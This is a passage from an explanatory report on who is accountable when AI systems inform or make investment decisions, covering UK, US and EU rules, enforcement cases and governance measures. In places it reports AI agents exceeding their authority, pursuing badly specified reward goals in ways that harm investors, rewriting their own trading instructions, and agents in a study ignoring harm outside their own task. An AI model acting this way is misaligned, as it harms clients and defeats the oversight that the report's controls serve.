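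The guide doesn't create new rules. Ropes & Gray (2026) had already reported that the FCA planned no AI-specific rules and would expect firms to show how their governance works in practice. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complains that the guide does little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Other lawyers are worried by what it reveals. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports their warnings of tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms.

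Examples can't define "reasonable steps" for every firm, but they do affect arguments about whether a manager took them. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that such overreliance is one of the concerns raised in the guide. A senior manager whose firm had no plan for a supplier's failure would now find it harder to say that nobody had raised the issue.

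On 24 November the FCA added a statement about AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. When regulated firms use agents, their obligations still rest with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports.

### Care and loyalty in the US

American investment advisers, which include most asset managers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained in a 2019 interpretation that this consists of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

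The duty of care requires an adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, to seek the best execution of trades when the adviser chooses the broker, and to provide monitoring for as long as the relationship calls for it. The adviser must understand the client's objectives, or an institutional client's mandate, and must investigate an investment well enough not to rely on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". An adviser who passes on an AI's forecast of the shipping company's earnings may therefore have breached this duty if a reasonable investigation would have revealed that the company's debts were in the wrong currency, but has a good defence if even a careful analyst would have missed it.

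Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser may not put its own interests ahead of the client's, and must disclose conflicts fully enough for the client to give informed consent. This duty can apply to an AI's settings. If they favour the adviser, as they favoured the manager in the simulation by Kurz and colleagues, the adviser must notice and disclose that preference. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise such conflicts when they used predictive technology with investors. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these conflicts remain subject to the general duty of loyalty.

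The SEC can also penalise an adviser for failing reasonably to supervise "another person" who breaks the law. That provision applies more clearly to an employee who misuses AI than to an AI agent that acts alone. But advisers must also have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, so an adviser that lets an agent trade without any such policy has itself broken a rule the SEC can enforce.

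The most specific American material on AI agents comes from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers. FINRA doesn't supervise investment advisers as such, so its views are only a guide for a typical asset manager. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached the result. It also warns that badly designed reward functions could lead an agent to pursue a goal in ways that harm investors.

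A FINRA report suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an AI agent can access, where to require human involvement, how to log the agent's actions, and how to restrict its behaviour. The report creates no new obligations. Its suggestions are more useful than a general reminder to supervise for someone who only observes the agent. Access limits and logs still work when nobody approves individual trades, although the firm needs to assign someone to act on the logs.

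### Management bodies and the AI Act in the EU

ESMA takes the clearest position of these regulators. In a May 2024 statement on retail investment services, it said that a firm's management body remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them, and that it expects the management body to understand how the firm uses AI. The statement also covers staff who use a public chatbot for their work, even when senior management doesn't know they are using it.

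That statement is about retail services, but binding EU law applies a similar principle more widely. Under Article 54 of the 2017 regulation that supplements MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, a firm that gives advice or manages portfolios partly or wholly through an automated system is as responsible for assessing whether an investment suits the client as it would be without the system. The rule was written for simpler software, but its wording also covers AI agents.

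The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements for permitted systems to the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III. The financial uses on the list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The credit category doesn't cover lending to companies. The annex also doesn't mention trading, a company's decision to build a factory, or portfolio decisions, although summaries of the Act sometimes include portfolio decisions.

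The annex does include software that monitors and evaluates employees' performance. An AI that scores a portfolio manager's performance can therefore be high-risk even if one that chooses her investments is not.

In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under one requirement that investment committees might find useful, providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. A fund can adopt this standard, but the Act will not require it to.

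### Whether a board can rely on AI as an expert

The directors who approve a bottling plant owe their duty to the company. In the UK, section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires each director to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and experience expected of anyone in that role, plus any extra that the director has. A director who used to build forecasting models must therefore meet a higher standard when the board reviews an AI's forecast than one who used to run a brewery.

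Directors can't check everything themselves, so company law lets them rely on others, within limits:

| | Whose information a director can rely on | Main conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, section 141(e) | Company records, officers, employees, board committees, and other persons with professional or expert competence | Good faith. For outside experts, reasonable belief in their competence and careful selection | The director is "fully protected" |
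| Australia, section 189 | Employees, professional advisers, experts, other directors and board committees | Good faith and an independent assessment of the advice | The law presumes that the reliance was reasonable |
| UK | No general list in the Companies Act | Courts ask whether the reliance was reasonable and whether the director kept supervising | A court may excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably |

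Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the statute protects directors' reliance on an outside expert only if the expert is a "person". Under state law, that term covers companies and partnerships but not software. A director who bases her vote on a chatbot's answer about whether a new plant will pay for itself can't easily claim that she relied on an expert.

There are three ways round this. The finance director could present the AI's forecast as part of his own report, which would bring it under the protection for officers. This is the most likely arrangement, and it makes him the person the board should question. The company could rely on the AI's supplier as an expert, but the supplier's expertise is probably in software, not in the demand for bottled drinks. The company could also treat the forecast as one of its "records", but that word more naturally describes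 accounts and minutes than a prediction, and a director would be unwise to depend on it.

All these routes require good faith, so a director who knew that the AI's last three forecasts were badly wrong would be in a weak position. Australian law also requires a director to make an independent assessment, taking account of what she knows about the company and how complicated the company is. Reading a polished summary would hardly be enough, but she wouldn't have to rebuild the model.

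UK directors must exercise independent judgement. In a case that followed the collapse of Barings Bank, the High Court held in 1999 that directors can delegate and trust competent people to a reasonable extent, but must keep enough knowledge of the business to supervise them. A board that uses AI forecasts therefore probably needs at least one way to test them independently of the system that produced them.

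Directors seldom have to pay damages for an honest mistake, even one that looks careless afterwards. Delaware courts presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith, and a shareholder normally has to show gross negligence to prove a breach of the duty of care. Many companies' charters also exempt directors from damages for breaching that duty. Whether an AI counts as an expert will therefore affect how most boards prepare for a vote much more often than it affects whether directors pay damages.

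### A professional's reasonable basis

The analyst and portfolio manager may also have professional duties. CFA Institute's Standard V(A) requires members, and candidates for its qualification, to be diligent, independent and thorough, and to have a "reasonable and adequate basis" for any investment analysis, recommendation or action. The standard isn't law and doesn't bind anyone else, but a member who breaks it can lose the qualification.

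The institute's guidance on quantitative models gives a fair idea of what this means for AI. Members have to understand a model's assumptions and limitations and how its results fed into the decision, but they don't have to be experts in every technical aspect of it. When they use someone else's research, they have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether it is sound.

An analyst could meet this standard with an AI-written memo about the shipping company, for example by tracing the debt figures to the accounts, testing how the valuation changes if freight rates fall by a fifth, and checking whether the AI had access to the latest loan agreement. She doesn't need to know how the language model works internally. But if she can say only that the AI has usually been right, she has evidence for trusting it in general but very little for this purchase.

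The standard applies to "action" as well as analysis, which makes it hard to meet for someone who only observes the trades. A portfolio manager who reads about overnight trades in the morning had no view of any particular trade when it happened. She can only argue that her basis was her knowledge of how the system chooses trades, as CFA Institute's post on AI trading suggests. That argument is weaker if the system has rewritten its instructions since she last studied it.

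### Answering for what one can't control

By January 2026, lawyers were asking the FCA for clarity, and *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported concerns that gaps in the rules could leave senior managers liable for AI failures. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) describes a related objection, that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand. The FCA responds that it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to have that understanding.

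The Mills Review says that firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes even where parts of a model's behaviour are outside their direct control. This seems to confirm the critics' fears, but a senior manager who has to explain an outcome isn't automatically liable for it. Section 66A makes her liable only if she failed to take reasonable steps, so the law already makes some allowance for lack of control. The American duty of care and the protections for directors also depend mainly on how people behaved.

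An observer still has steps she can take. Suppose an AI agent makes 4,000 trades a year and a proper check of each takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take about 670 hours, which defeats the purpose of using the agent. Checking a random 150 would take 25 hours. If 2% of trades have a particular fault, the chance of finding at least one example is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 95%

If only one trade in 1,000 has the fault, the chance drops to about 14%. Sampling is therefore a sensible step against common faults but a poor one against rare, expensive ones, for which she would need hard limits that the agent can't exceed. If neither sampling nor limits work, the remaining step is not to use the agent for that task. A manager who approved an uncontrollable system can't defend herself by saying that it couldn't be controlled.

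This reply depends on her having had the power to refuse the system. If the chief executive bought it and the operations chief just has it in her Statement of Responsibilities, she could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she had little control over, with the regulator's approval. Putting her objections in writing gives her some protection, but an investigation can damage a career even when it ends without a penalty. The critics are also right that "reasonable" is uncomfortably vague for a new technology. A manager who can't tell how much checking is enough may do too much, or may avoid a useful system altogether.

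The rules may also be too lenient. They can leave no one to blame when a carefully tested system fails, though that is arguably the right result. The reasonable-steps test is more troubling because it compares a manager with her competent peers. If most firms let approvers spend three minutes on a 60-page memo, it becomes harder to show that three minutes was unreasonable.

The existing rules are clear enough about who is accountable. They give that person, especially if she is an observer, much less help in deciding on Monday morning how much of the weekend's trading to check.

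## What enforcement and court cases reveal

Regulators were applying these duties to automated investment systems years before language models could write memos. In 2011, US authorities brought enforcement actions against AXA Rosenberg, a California asset manager, over an error in its software. The SEC (2012) later described them as the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

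### An error the founder kept quiet

AXA Rosenberg's system chose investments largely without human involvement. One model estimated which companies were good value, another estimated risk, and an "optimizer" balanced the two to build each client's portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers made a mistake when they connected it to the optimizer. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), some parts of the risk model sent decimals and others percentages, and the optimizer did not convert the decimals.

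An invented example shows why this matters. A fund holds equal amounts of 100 shares, all in one industry. Each share has a volatility of 20% from its own news, which mostly cancels out across the fund and leaves 20/√100 = 2%. Events that hit the whole industry add 6%, which doesn't cancel out. The fund's true volatility is:

√(2² + 6²) = 6.3%

If the industry figure arrives as 0.06 instead of 6, the optimizer calculates:

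√(2² + 0.06²) = 2.0%

The fund looks safe, so the optimizer does little to spread its investments across industries. AXA Rosenberg's clients did complain that too much of their money was in certain industries.

In June 2009 an employee working on a replacement risk model compared it with the existing one, got unexpected results, and traced them to the error. He wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman and the original designer of the system, told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and not fix it until the replacement was ready. The employee asked whether the global chief investment officer should know, and Rosenberg said no.

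| Date | Who learned of the error |
|---|---|
| Late June 2009 | Rosenberg, the director of the group's research company and a few of its employees |
| September 2009 | Other employees, but not every member of the investment committee that approved the correction |
| November 2009 | The global chief executive, from an employee who felt he had to tell him |
| 31 March 2010 | SEC staff, on the day they arrived to examine the firm |
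| 15 April 2010 | Clients |

The investment committee had formal authority over changes to the system and used it, but the members who didn't know they were correcting an error had no reason to ask how long it had lasted or what it had cost. In October 2009 a board director did raise the system's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The directors couldn't easily check his answer, because only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted employees had full access to the code.

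The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million, which they recovered in full. NYU Law's *Barr Rosenberg Research Center LLC* records that the holding company, the asset manager and the research company that built the system shared a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and agreed to be barred from the industry, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC took no action against a senior executive who had played a limited part in the concealment, had argued for telling the chief executive, and later gave investigators detailed help. It brought enforcement actions against the firms and Rosenberg, but not against the two programmers.

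As far as the SEC's findings show, nobody knew about the error for the first 26 months. That period resembles a responsibility gap, if responsibility is taken narrowly to mean blame. Clients still recovered their losses from those months, but through a settlement about concealment. If the firm had told clients about the error in June 2009, it would have had a much better defence, and they might have had to rely on their contracts to recover the money.

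### A weakness that Two Sigma knew about

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses computer models to forecast the performance of securities. In its January 2025 order, the SEC found that by March 2019 employees had recognised weaknesses in the protection of some models, but that the firm didn't address them until August 2023, about four years and five months later. Unauthorised changes to the models continued for about 21 months, from November 2021 to August 2023. The CFA Institute post describes a researcher modifying live models for "nearly four years", which matches neither period.

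The difference matters for accountability because Two Sigma had about 32 months to fix the weakness before anyone is alleged to have exploited it. During that time its managers only needed to stop model builders from changing the settings after the firm had approved them, which didn't require detecting a fraud.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises its civil complaint against Jian Wu, who built models at Two Sigma. Wu allegedly altered at least 14 models so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while telling the firm that their forecasts were original.

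Copied forecasts can do harm even when the original is good. Suppose two forecasts each have a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has a typical error of 10/√2, or about 7 points. If one secretly copies the other, the error is still 10, and a firm that believes it is 7 will invest too much on the strength of the forecast. Wu's changes allegedly made Two Sigma trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended and cost certain clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid.

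Criminal prosecutors brought a separate case against Wu. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, says that he also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and received about $23 million in inflated year-end pay. When the firm uncovered the scheme, he allegedly made more changes to hide the earlier ones. Two Sigma fired him in 2024. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025, and the charges remain allegations.

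Two Sigma's two advisory companies paid penalties of $45 million each. The SEC charged them with lacking adequate written policies for the known weaknesses and failing to supervise Wu. The $90 million also covered an unrelated breach of whistleblower protection rules, so not all of it was for poor control over models. The SEC's order charged the companies but none of the managers who could have fixed the weaknesses.

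### Who set the stop-loss

The dispute between Tyndaris, a Monaco-based investment manager, and its wealthy client Samathur Li Kin-kan came closer to testing who is accountable for an AI's own decisions. Li wanted a fund that traded without human emotion or bias. Tyndaris offered him one run by K1, a system that the Austrian company 42.cx had developed to predict market sentiment from news and social media.

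K1 began trading for Li in December 2017. Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* reports that the account held $2.5 billion at its peak, of which $250 million was Li's cash and the rest was borrowed through Citigroup. On 14 February 2018 the account lost $20.5 million, which was 0.8% of the whole account but 8.2% of Li's own money. Most of the damage to Li therefore came from the borrowing, which people had arranged, whether or not K1's trade was sound.

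Li's investment company demanded that trading stop. Tyndaris sued it for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and the company counterclaimed for $23 million, alleging misrepresentation, as Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund* reports. The court would have had to decide what Tyndaris had said about K1 and whether it was true, which is a different question from whether K1 had traded well. Tyndaris denied exaggerating and said it had never guaranteed a profit.

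The most revealing disagreement was over who or what set the stop-losses, orders that close a position automatically once losses reach a set level. The loss on 14 February came from one of these orders. According to the parties' legal submissions, as described in Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), K1 was supposed to set the levels itself. But Financial Advisor reports that Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, said in an interview that K1 wasn't designed to do so and only produced signals about sentiment. If Mattes was right, a person chose the level that triggered the loss, even though the fund's attraction was that no person would intervene. Otherwise, the developer had misdescribed its own product. A record of who or what set each order would have settled the question.

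The parties settled in May 2020, according to the law firm Collyer Bristow, so the court never ruled on the question. The litigation was between the manager and the client's company, and 42.cx was not a party. Simmons & Simmons had expected someone to argue eventually that an AI's independent decision broke the chain of causation and so freed the defendant from liability, but the firm doubted that a court would be persuaded.

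### Cases from 2025 and 2026

More recent cases are reported as being about AI more often than they centre on an AI's decision. Bishop's *Fake Hedge Funder Pleads Out To $5M AI Trading Scam* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the head of Tadrus Capital admitted lying to people who had put more than $5 million into his supposedly AI-powered hedge fund. He had promised guaranteed double-digit returns, an old kind of fraud now sold with claims about AI. Charles River Associates' *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) describes a growing number of class actions in which shareholders allege that public companies' statements to investors were misleading.

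A lawsuit against AlphaQuest, a quantitative hedge fund that managed about $2 billion, is closer to the subject. When the fund closed in 2026 after three years of losses, it offered $2.7 million to a Dutch foundation that had invested $45 million, according to Hedgeweek's *Investor sues AlphaQuest after fund wind down alleging trading control failures*. The foundation is suing the fund and its founder, Nigol Koulajian, alleging that he lost control over parts of the trading operation and broke an agreement about who would be repaid first. AlphaQuest has asked the court to dismiss the case as an attempt to extract money the investor isn't owed, Hedgeweek's *AlphaQuest dismisses investor lawsuit as ‘billionaire tantrum’* reports. Neither report describes the fund's systems as generative AI, so even this case can't show how a court would treat an investment chosen by a language model or an AI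 agent.

### What the FCA found before anything went wrong

Supervisors can also look for weak controls at firms that haven't had a scandal. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money rather than clients'. FCA staff read each firm's compliance self-assessment, requested data and held meetings.

Every firm had adequate controls to block bad orders before they reached the market, and most understood the rules well. The weaknesses were mainly in the organisation around the algorithms:

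- Some firms' lists of algorithms didn't name the people approved to operate them, and some firms hadn't recorded who owned the trading controls.
- Some had no written definition of a "material" change to an algorithm, or gave the board no information about new releases.
- Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the algorithms to challenge them.
- Some firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms didn't understand how the suppliers had developed them. Firms using such algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulation tests.

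The review also describes firms with better practices. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some checked afterwards for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Either practice would have been relevant at Two Sigma, but someone who changes a model secretly doesn't submit the change for approval, so a firm also needs software that blocks unapproved changes.

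CFA Institute presents the review as evidence of persistent weaknesses "across the industry". That overstates the findings, because the review covered ten firms chosen from one kind of business, and the FCA mostly attributes each weakness to "some firms" and reports improvement since its 2018 review. The consequences were mild. The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and obtained attestations from two of them, formally confirming that they had done what it asked. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA said it had made no further data requests since the review.

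### Who paid, and for what

Firms have paid nearly all the money. In the AXA Rosenberg case, repayments and penalties came to $244.5 million, of which Rosenberg personally paid about 1%. In the Two Sigma case, the firm's total was $255 million, and the SEC is still seeking a penalty and repayment of gains from Wu. The individuals have also faced consequences other than payments. Rosenberg lost the right to work in the industry, and Wu faces up to 20 years in prison on each of three charges.

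Both men had, or allegedly had, real control over the models and used it to deceive their colleagues, so neither resembles a moral crumple zone. The people in the middle fared better than that theory would predict. The authorities took no action against the programmers who made the AXA Rosenberg error or the executive who wanted to report it. But a junior analyst would be more likely to take the blame through a quiet dismissal or a missed promotion, which public records don't show.

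Independent suppliers paid nothing in these cases. The research company that built AXA Rosenberg's system shared the penalty, but it belonged to the same group and was a registered adviser. 42.cx was not part of the litigation. A client normally has a contract with the manager but not with the manager's supplier, so a manager who wants the supplier to bear part of a loss has to arrange that in its contract with the supplier.

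The AXA Rosenberg case began with a model's bad output, but the SEC charged Rosenberg with fraud for concealing the error and delaying its correction. At Two Sigma the problems were in supervision and the control of changes, and the main allegation in the Tyndaris dispute was about disclosure. An asset manager could take these cases as reassurance that a firm that supervises its models and admits its errors has little to fear.

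Enforcement cases can't show how often failures involve concealment, because they are a selected sample. Regulators look for conduct they can charge, and their orders describe that conduct. Suppose 100 systems fail, 80 through honest errors that firms report and 20 through errors that people conceal. If regulators pursue 5% of the honest errors and 60% of the concealed ones, they bring 4 cases over honest errors and 12 over concealed ones. Concealment then appears in 75% of the cases, although it occurred in only 20% of the failures.

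Discovery also depends partly on luck. An AXA Rosenberg employee found the scaling error because the firm happened to be building a new risk model. Clients are less likely to complain about an error that makes them money, and private settlements can keep other errors out of public view. The FCA's review is a useful check because its staff did not start from a known failure. They still found unclear ownership and poorly defined changes, so these weaknesses aren't confined to firms that end up in court, although the findings can't show how often they lead to losses.

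### How far old models are a guide to new ones

The Two Sigma case applies most directly to systems that rewrite their own instructions, because in both situations a firm approves one version of a model and trades on another. But if an AI agent makes the change, there may be no employee like Wu to prosecute or supervise, so the SEC would have to rely mainly on its other charge, that the firm lacked adequate written policies.

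The cause of a loss may be harder to trace when an AI system is involved. AXA Rosenberg's error was in identifiable code, written by known people, and the firm could quantify the damage. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, warned in July 2025 that it can be exceedingly difficult to establish why an opaque AI system produced a particular output, according to Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*. That complicates any claim where a client must prove what caused a loss. Keeping the exact version of the model and its inputs would help, because the firm could at least rerun the decision many times, as Steward's developers did with their edits.

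AI may also change whose state of mind courts examine. In B2C2 v Quoine, a Singapore dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, the judge had to decide how to assess knowledge of a mistaken price when a program had made the trades. He looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the program, because it was largely deterministic. Simmons & Simmons point out that the answer could differ if a system acts independently of its programmers. If an agent rewrote its trading rules on Saturday, a court might instead ask what the people who switched it on for Monday knew about the changes.

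## Ways of assigning responsibility and the evidence for each

Several of these failures depended on decisions that a firm could have made in advance, such as who could change a model, who had to be told about an error, or who set a stop-loss. Regulators, consultants and academics recommend various ways of assigning these responsibilities. None of the evidence for these methods comes from a working investment committee, and some of the most confidently stated recommendations are not based on any test.

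| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | State of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named human owner for each system | Everyone assumes that someone else is checking | Tested on teams of AI agents, not on people | A scapegoat, if the owner lacks power |
| Written decision rights | Staff widen the system's role, or don't dare to overrule it | Experiments on overriding; the written record is only advice | Slower changes |
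| Committee approval of limits and escalation triggers | Engineers end up choosing how much risk to take | Advice, with one loosely related experiment | Committee time and technical help |
| Recording one's own view first | The AI's answer shapes the reviewer's | Tested in medicine, with mixed results | Time, and less benefit from good advice |
| A dated record of each approval | Nobody can show what people approved | Court and enforcement cases; no experiment | Paperwork that can become a ritual |
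| Triggers that reopen a decision | An approval outlives its reasons | Advice, supported by research on failing projects | False alarms |
| Logs of overrides and time near limits | People have authority but never use it | Useful for diagnosis; untested as a remedy | Someone has to read them |
| A tested means of stopping the system | The off-switch exists only on paper | Experiments on AI systems; drills are only advice | Interrupted work |

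### An owner with the power to act

The owner of an AI system receives its alerts, knows what it may do and explains its mistakes. A firm can't name an owner for a system it has forgotten. According to INFORMS (2026), an association for operations research, organisations often can't produce a complete list of their AI agents.

The most direct test of ownership used AI agents in place of employees. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked teams of nine agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With the most capable model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software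 than for software written by a single agent. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the job, even when they saw harm elsewhere.

Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. Making one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked on three of the five models. Only combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked reliably. The lead that worked had both a duty and the means to carry it out, though people might respond differently because, unlike AI agents, they have careers to protect.

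Naming someone as the owner of an AI system gives them responsibility for it but not power over it, so in many cases the objection that this creates a scapegoat is right. An owner needs to be able to refuse the system, narrow its permissions, switch it off and pay for checks without asking the executive who bought it. If the operations chief can't do those things, the firm should name someone who can, even if that is the chief executive. However, an owner with these powers will sometimes delay a system that would have made money.

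The owner should also be a person. In one experiment, some managers accepted less responsibility for the work of an "AI employee". Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write in their summary of the experiment that presenting AI as an employee didn't meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt it, so firms lose little by keeping it off the organisation chart. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment that runs until December 2027, tests whether accountability for an AI's errors changes how people use its demand forecasts.

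### Who may overrule, change or widen the system

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an AI system may do in one workflow. The contract has three tiers. At the lowest, the system only advises. At the middle tier, it acts when specified checks pass, and at the highest, it completes a defined class of routine actions without prior approval. Moving up a tier requires a new decision, however well the system has performed.

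In Holmström's conceptual proposal, which uses customer billing as its example, the manager of the workflow proposes the use and owns the record. Technical staff supply evidence that the system can do the job, risk and legal staff review the terms, and a senior business owner approves the tier, which sets what the system may do. If the model, data or policy changes, the record must be approved again. In a fund, the middle tier might allow overnight rebalancing only if prices are up to date and the trades total less than 1% of the fund.

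CFA Institute's post on AI trading similarly recommends separating the authority to design a system from the job of running it, so that no single team can quietly increase the system's autonomy. This is also advice rather than evidence, though the Two Sigma case shows the risk of letting model builders change settings after approval.

Experiments have examined the effects of giving people the right to overrule an AI. The University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) reports that in online tasks with 161 people, early power to overrule the AI made participants more motivated and better able to understand complex tasks. But people may lose money by using that power. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, managers set bonuses for people who could follow an AI's advice or depart from it. Workplace Journal's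 *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports that managers often paid less to those who departed from the advice, even when their judgement had produced better results.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined what support they received. Advisers could override it, but People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, drawing on a brief by the EU's data protection supervisor, reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because overriding the algorithm drew attention from higher up. The advisers also had too many cases and little guidance on when to intervene.

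An investment firm that lets people override the AI's recommendations should decide beforehand how it will judge those who do. It could review a year's overrides together, considering what each person knew at the time, so that one unlucky trade doesn't determine someone's bonus.

### Limits that the committee approves

CFA Institute's post recommends treating an AI agent's risk limits, liquidity thresholds and escalation triggers as decisions about how much risk to take. The firm would approve them through the same channels as its investment policy statement. Committees would also hold periodic "agent challenge" sessions to work through stress scenarios and ways the system could fail. The post cites no tests of these recommendations.

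An experiment led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives some indirect support for approving specific rules. Participants watched a die roll and earned more for reporting higher numbers. According to People Managing People, 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When a machine reported for them, people who had to give it explicit rules asked for honesty about 75% of the time, compared with 12% for those who only set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

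The stakes were at most 60 cents, far less than in a pension fund. Still, a committee that tells an agent to maximise returns within the policy has also chosen a goal and left the method to it. If the committee approves a 5% cap on each holding, a ban on new borrowing and a halt after a 3% fall in a day, the trustees can question those specific limits. Members will need technical help to set them, and a halt that is too sensitive will wake people at night unnecessarily.

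### A view recorded before the AI's answer

An analyst who writes down her own forecast before seeing the AI's can't later mistake the AI's forecast for her own. Medical researchers have tested whether working in this order also improves decisions.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI's help. Eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings, and 11 saw them immediately. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI slightly less often (89% of findings against 91%) and were no more accurate. This group changed only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's answers. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, they were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%), but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). These small differences are uncertain because so few people took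 part, but they suggest that recording a diagnosis first reduces the influence of both good and bad advice.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a larger trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), 70 American doctors assessed written cases. They scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctors did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both scores were higher than the 75% they achieved without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored about 9 percentage points higher when the AI went first.

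The trial also found that the AI copied the doctors. Although it was told to analyse each case independently, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when it received the doctor's answers with the case, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An analyst who includes her recorded view in the prompt may therefore get her own opinion back as confirmation.

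Writing down a view doesn't commit anyone to it. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made their own numerical estimates first, then moved them about halfway to the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave their initial forecast about 35% of the weight after seeing recommendations from two AI systems.

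This practice is therefore better justified as a source of evidence about how an analyst reached her view than as a way to improve decisions. Neither medical study found a significant difference in time between the two orders, but forming an independent view of a company takes much longer than forming one of an X-ray, so firms may want to reserve the practice for large decisions.

### Records that don't become a ritual

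A useful record of an approval includes the version of the AI model, the inputs and prompts, the scenarios with their probabilities, the reasons for the decision, any dissent, and what each person checked. Nobody seems to have compared firms that keep such records with firms that don't, so the evidence for keeping them comes from disputes like Tyndaris, where the two sides disagreed about who or what had set an order.

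People can comply with a record-keeping rule without thinking, especially if an AI fills in the reasons for them, but the design of the form matters somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. If agreeing with a forecast takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of explanation, the firm is encouraging people to agree. It should ask for the same short statement either way, such as the figure that the reviewer trusts least. Passing the work to someone else should not be free either, since managers in the organisation-chart experiment who reviewed an AI tool's drafts nearly always asked for another review when it cost nothing.

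A firm can also test reviewers directly by planting errors in draft memos and removing them before anyone makes a decision. If a reviewer really caught 80% of errors, as she claims, she would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of finding three or fewer of ten planted errors. A result that poor would show that her approval is less reliable than she thinks. It might also show that she has too little time, which is the firm's fault.

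### What the logs can reveal

CFA Institute's post recommends that a committee overseeing an AI agent regularly review how often the agent operates near its limits, where people have overridden it or referred a decision upwards, and how its behaviour changes with market conditions.

How often an agent's holdings are close to a limit shows whether the limit is restricting what it buys. For example, an agent may be allowed to hold up to 5% of a fund in one company. If its largest holding is between 4.8% and 5% on nine days out of ten, it would probably buy more if it could. Raising the cap to 7% would then be a decision to take more risk in that company, even if staff present it as a way to reduce alerts.

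Override logs are harder to interpret. According to People Managing People, an audit of a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence found that police followed its recommendation 95% of the time. The data protection supervisor accepts that this could reflect justified trust, but also asks how much independent judgement remains. If a log shows no overrides, a committee should read some of the cases rather than set a target number of overrides, which would only lead people to make pointless ones.

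### A stop that works

Clients have an interest in these controls too. In Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* (November 2026), Angelo Calvello imagines a pension fund about to invest in a $2 billion hedge fund whose organisation chart includes three AI agents. "Atlas" drafts trade ideas, "Sentinel" monitors risk against limits, and "Ledger" reconciles positions and drafts client reports. Each agent reports to a human, but the pension fund's staff don't know how to assess the agents.

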